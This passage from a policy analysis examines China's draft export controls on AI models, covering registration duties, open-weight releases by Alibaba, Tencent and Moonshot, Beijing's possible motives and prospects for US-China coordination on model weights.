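The registration duty is similar but already applies. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies, including exports it had started but not finished by 16 October. The duty applies if the company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other situations. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the information required, which includes the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Companies must file this information but don't have to wait for approval.

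It is less clear whether a developer must register an open release, though a cautious one would. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of a transaction that requires registration, and an open-weight licence permits use anywhere in the world. The form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group.

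According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration, and Beijing is using the registration to collect data before deciding what to license. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue's trigger for foreign control, they could block a similar sale through export law.

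### What Chinese developers have done since October

Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found in November that several Chinese developers had become more careful. Alibaba launched the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot nevertheless published the complete weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (People's Daily, 2026) called it the largest open model in the world, which puts it well above two trillion parameters. So at least one developer has openly released the kind of model the draft would restrict, and the Communist Party's main newspaper praised it for doing so. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies might rush out large models before the rules became final, since anything already public would be exempt. One release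 is not enough to show whether that is happening.

The draft is a weak explanation for Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights. If Alibaba had published them under the final rules, it could have expected an automatic licence, unless it doubted the ministry's promise or its model fell under a prohibition. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, before the draft appeared.

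Revenue is at least as plausible a motive. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and rival clouds can rent out any model it publishes without having paid to train it. That matters more as training gets more expensive, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Holding 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 63 H100s, so few people outside large companies and cloud providers could run such a model even if Alibaba published it. Open developers can still earn money from hosting, agent platforms and fine-tuning, as People's Daily argues, but their customers can also buy those services from other companies.

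The changes to Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fit the draft better, because it would ban exports of AI that writes certain kinds of malicious code and would give open releases no automatic licence. Removing such abilities could keep a model out of the prohibited category. The developers also had safety reasons to act. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. In August, two months before the draft, Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for a security review.

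The timing also gives some reason for doubt. Tencent released Hy4 less than a month after the announcement, which is long enough for some extra fine-tuning. But if Tencent left hacking material out of the original training data, it must have decided to do so much earlier. Which method it used also matters for safety, because outsiders can undo fine-tuning cheaply. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material from training is cost-effective but can't eliminate the risk.

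### Security, leverage or closure

The ministry presents the draft as a security measure that targets no particular country. It says hostile groups could use the listed hacking technologies against infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that other major economies have similar controls. This reasoning explains the prohibited entries well but is less convincing for the restrictions on leading models, which depend on a model's size and rank, regardless of what it can do. A hacker abroad could still query a restricted model, and a developer could still publish it with an automatic licence. ChinaTalk sees the entries on leading models, chip design and clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, though it notes that Xi Jinping has called such protection a national security matter.

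Beijing may instead want something to bargain with. The Taiwanese report *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* (聯合新聞網) describes the draft as a counter to American chip controls. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, reads it as a signal that China won't stand still just because its relations with the West are steadier. There is a precedent from 2020, when China added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business to a US company.

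Foreign users rely on Chinese models. People's Daily reported that Chinese models handled 119 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, and had led there for 29 weeks. But this reliance gives Beijing less leverage than its control of rare earths. A company that has downloaded a model can use it indefinitely, whereas a factory that loses its supply of magnets has to stop when its stock runs out. Beijing can only threaten to withhold future models, and the threat works only while Chinese models are better or cheaper than other open models.

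The evidence from November mostly suggests that Beijing is not preparing to close its open models altogether, as some foreign users fear. Alibaba's decision and the new duty to report exports are consistent with that fear, but a government about to end open releases would be unlikely to design a fast licence for them or have its main newspaper celebrate the largest one. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. This reading fits the draft best, since the licence requirement would give officials a power that they currently plan to use very little.

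### Copies already downloaded

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect the copies of Kimi K3, DeepSeek's models or the open Qwen models that people have already downloaded. China also could not recall those files if it later decided to restrict them.

Those copies would lose value only by comparison with newer models. In most recent measurements, open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If every developer stopped publishing improved weights, the gap would widen to 16 to 20 months after a year, assuming that closed models kept improving at the same pace. A hospital that uses an open model to summarise records might hardly notice, but a company that sells programming tools would probably have to switch to a closed model.

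### Whether the United States and China could act together

A control on weights by either the United States or China alone is weak because developers in the other country can supply a substitute. If all fifty top-ranked models come from these two countries, as Woodward and Rogoyski found, a joint control could in principle cover the whole frontier. But the two governments have so far not aligned their policies. China proposed the 10^26 threshold in October, and in November the United States deleted its own control with the same threshold.

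Even if the United States restored its control on model weights, Moonshot AI could still publish its next model and a criminal group in a third country could still download it, because both sets of rules allow open models.

Both governments would have to refuse permission to publish the most capable models. A US ban on publication would face a long fight over free speech. Other developers would also have to remain behind or withhold their best models too. In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition to build open frontier models with partners that include the French company Mistral AI and the Indian company Sarvam, according to Shivam. If all these conditions were met, outsiders might wait more than a year, instead of some months, for an equivalent of the best closed model. Theft would then become the main way to get one sooner.

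Such an agreement could keep models from criminals and small states. It would limit the two rivals much less, because each would go on training its own models. Each would also be tempted to break the agreement, since whichever country resumed publishing first could win back users worldwide. The other side would notice an open release, but a private transfer to an ally is much harder to detect. China's Commerce Ministry has already promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects and training.

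A narrower agreement about hacking looks more feasible. The Chinese draft would ban exports of certain offensive tools, some Chinese developers already remove such abilities from their models before release, and Anthropic limits Mythos to selected organisations. The ministry also says China wants to work with other countries, on equal terms, on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. The two governments would need to agree on a test of hacking ability, a score above which no developer may publish a model, and who may query such a model online, but not on a number of parameters or operations. China's draft doesn't settle who may query restricted models online.
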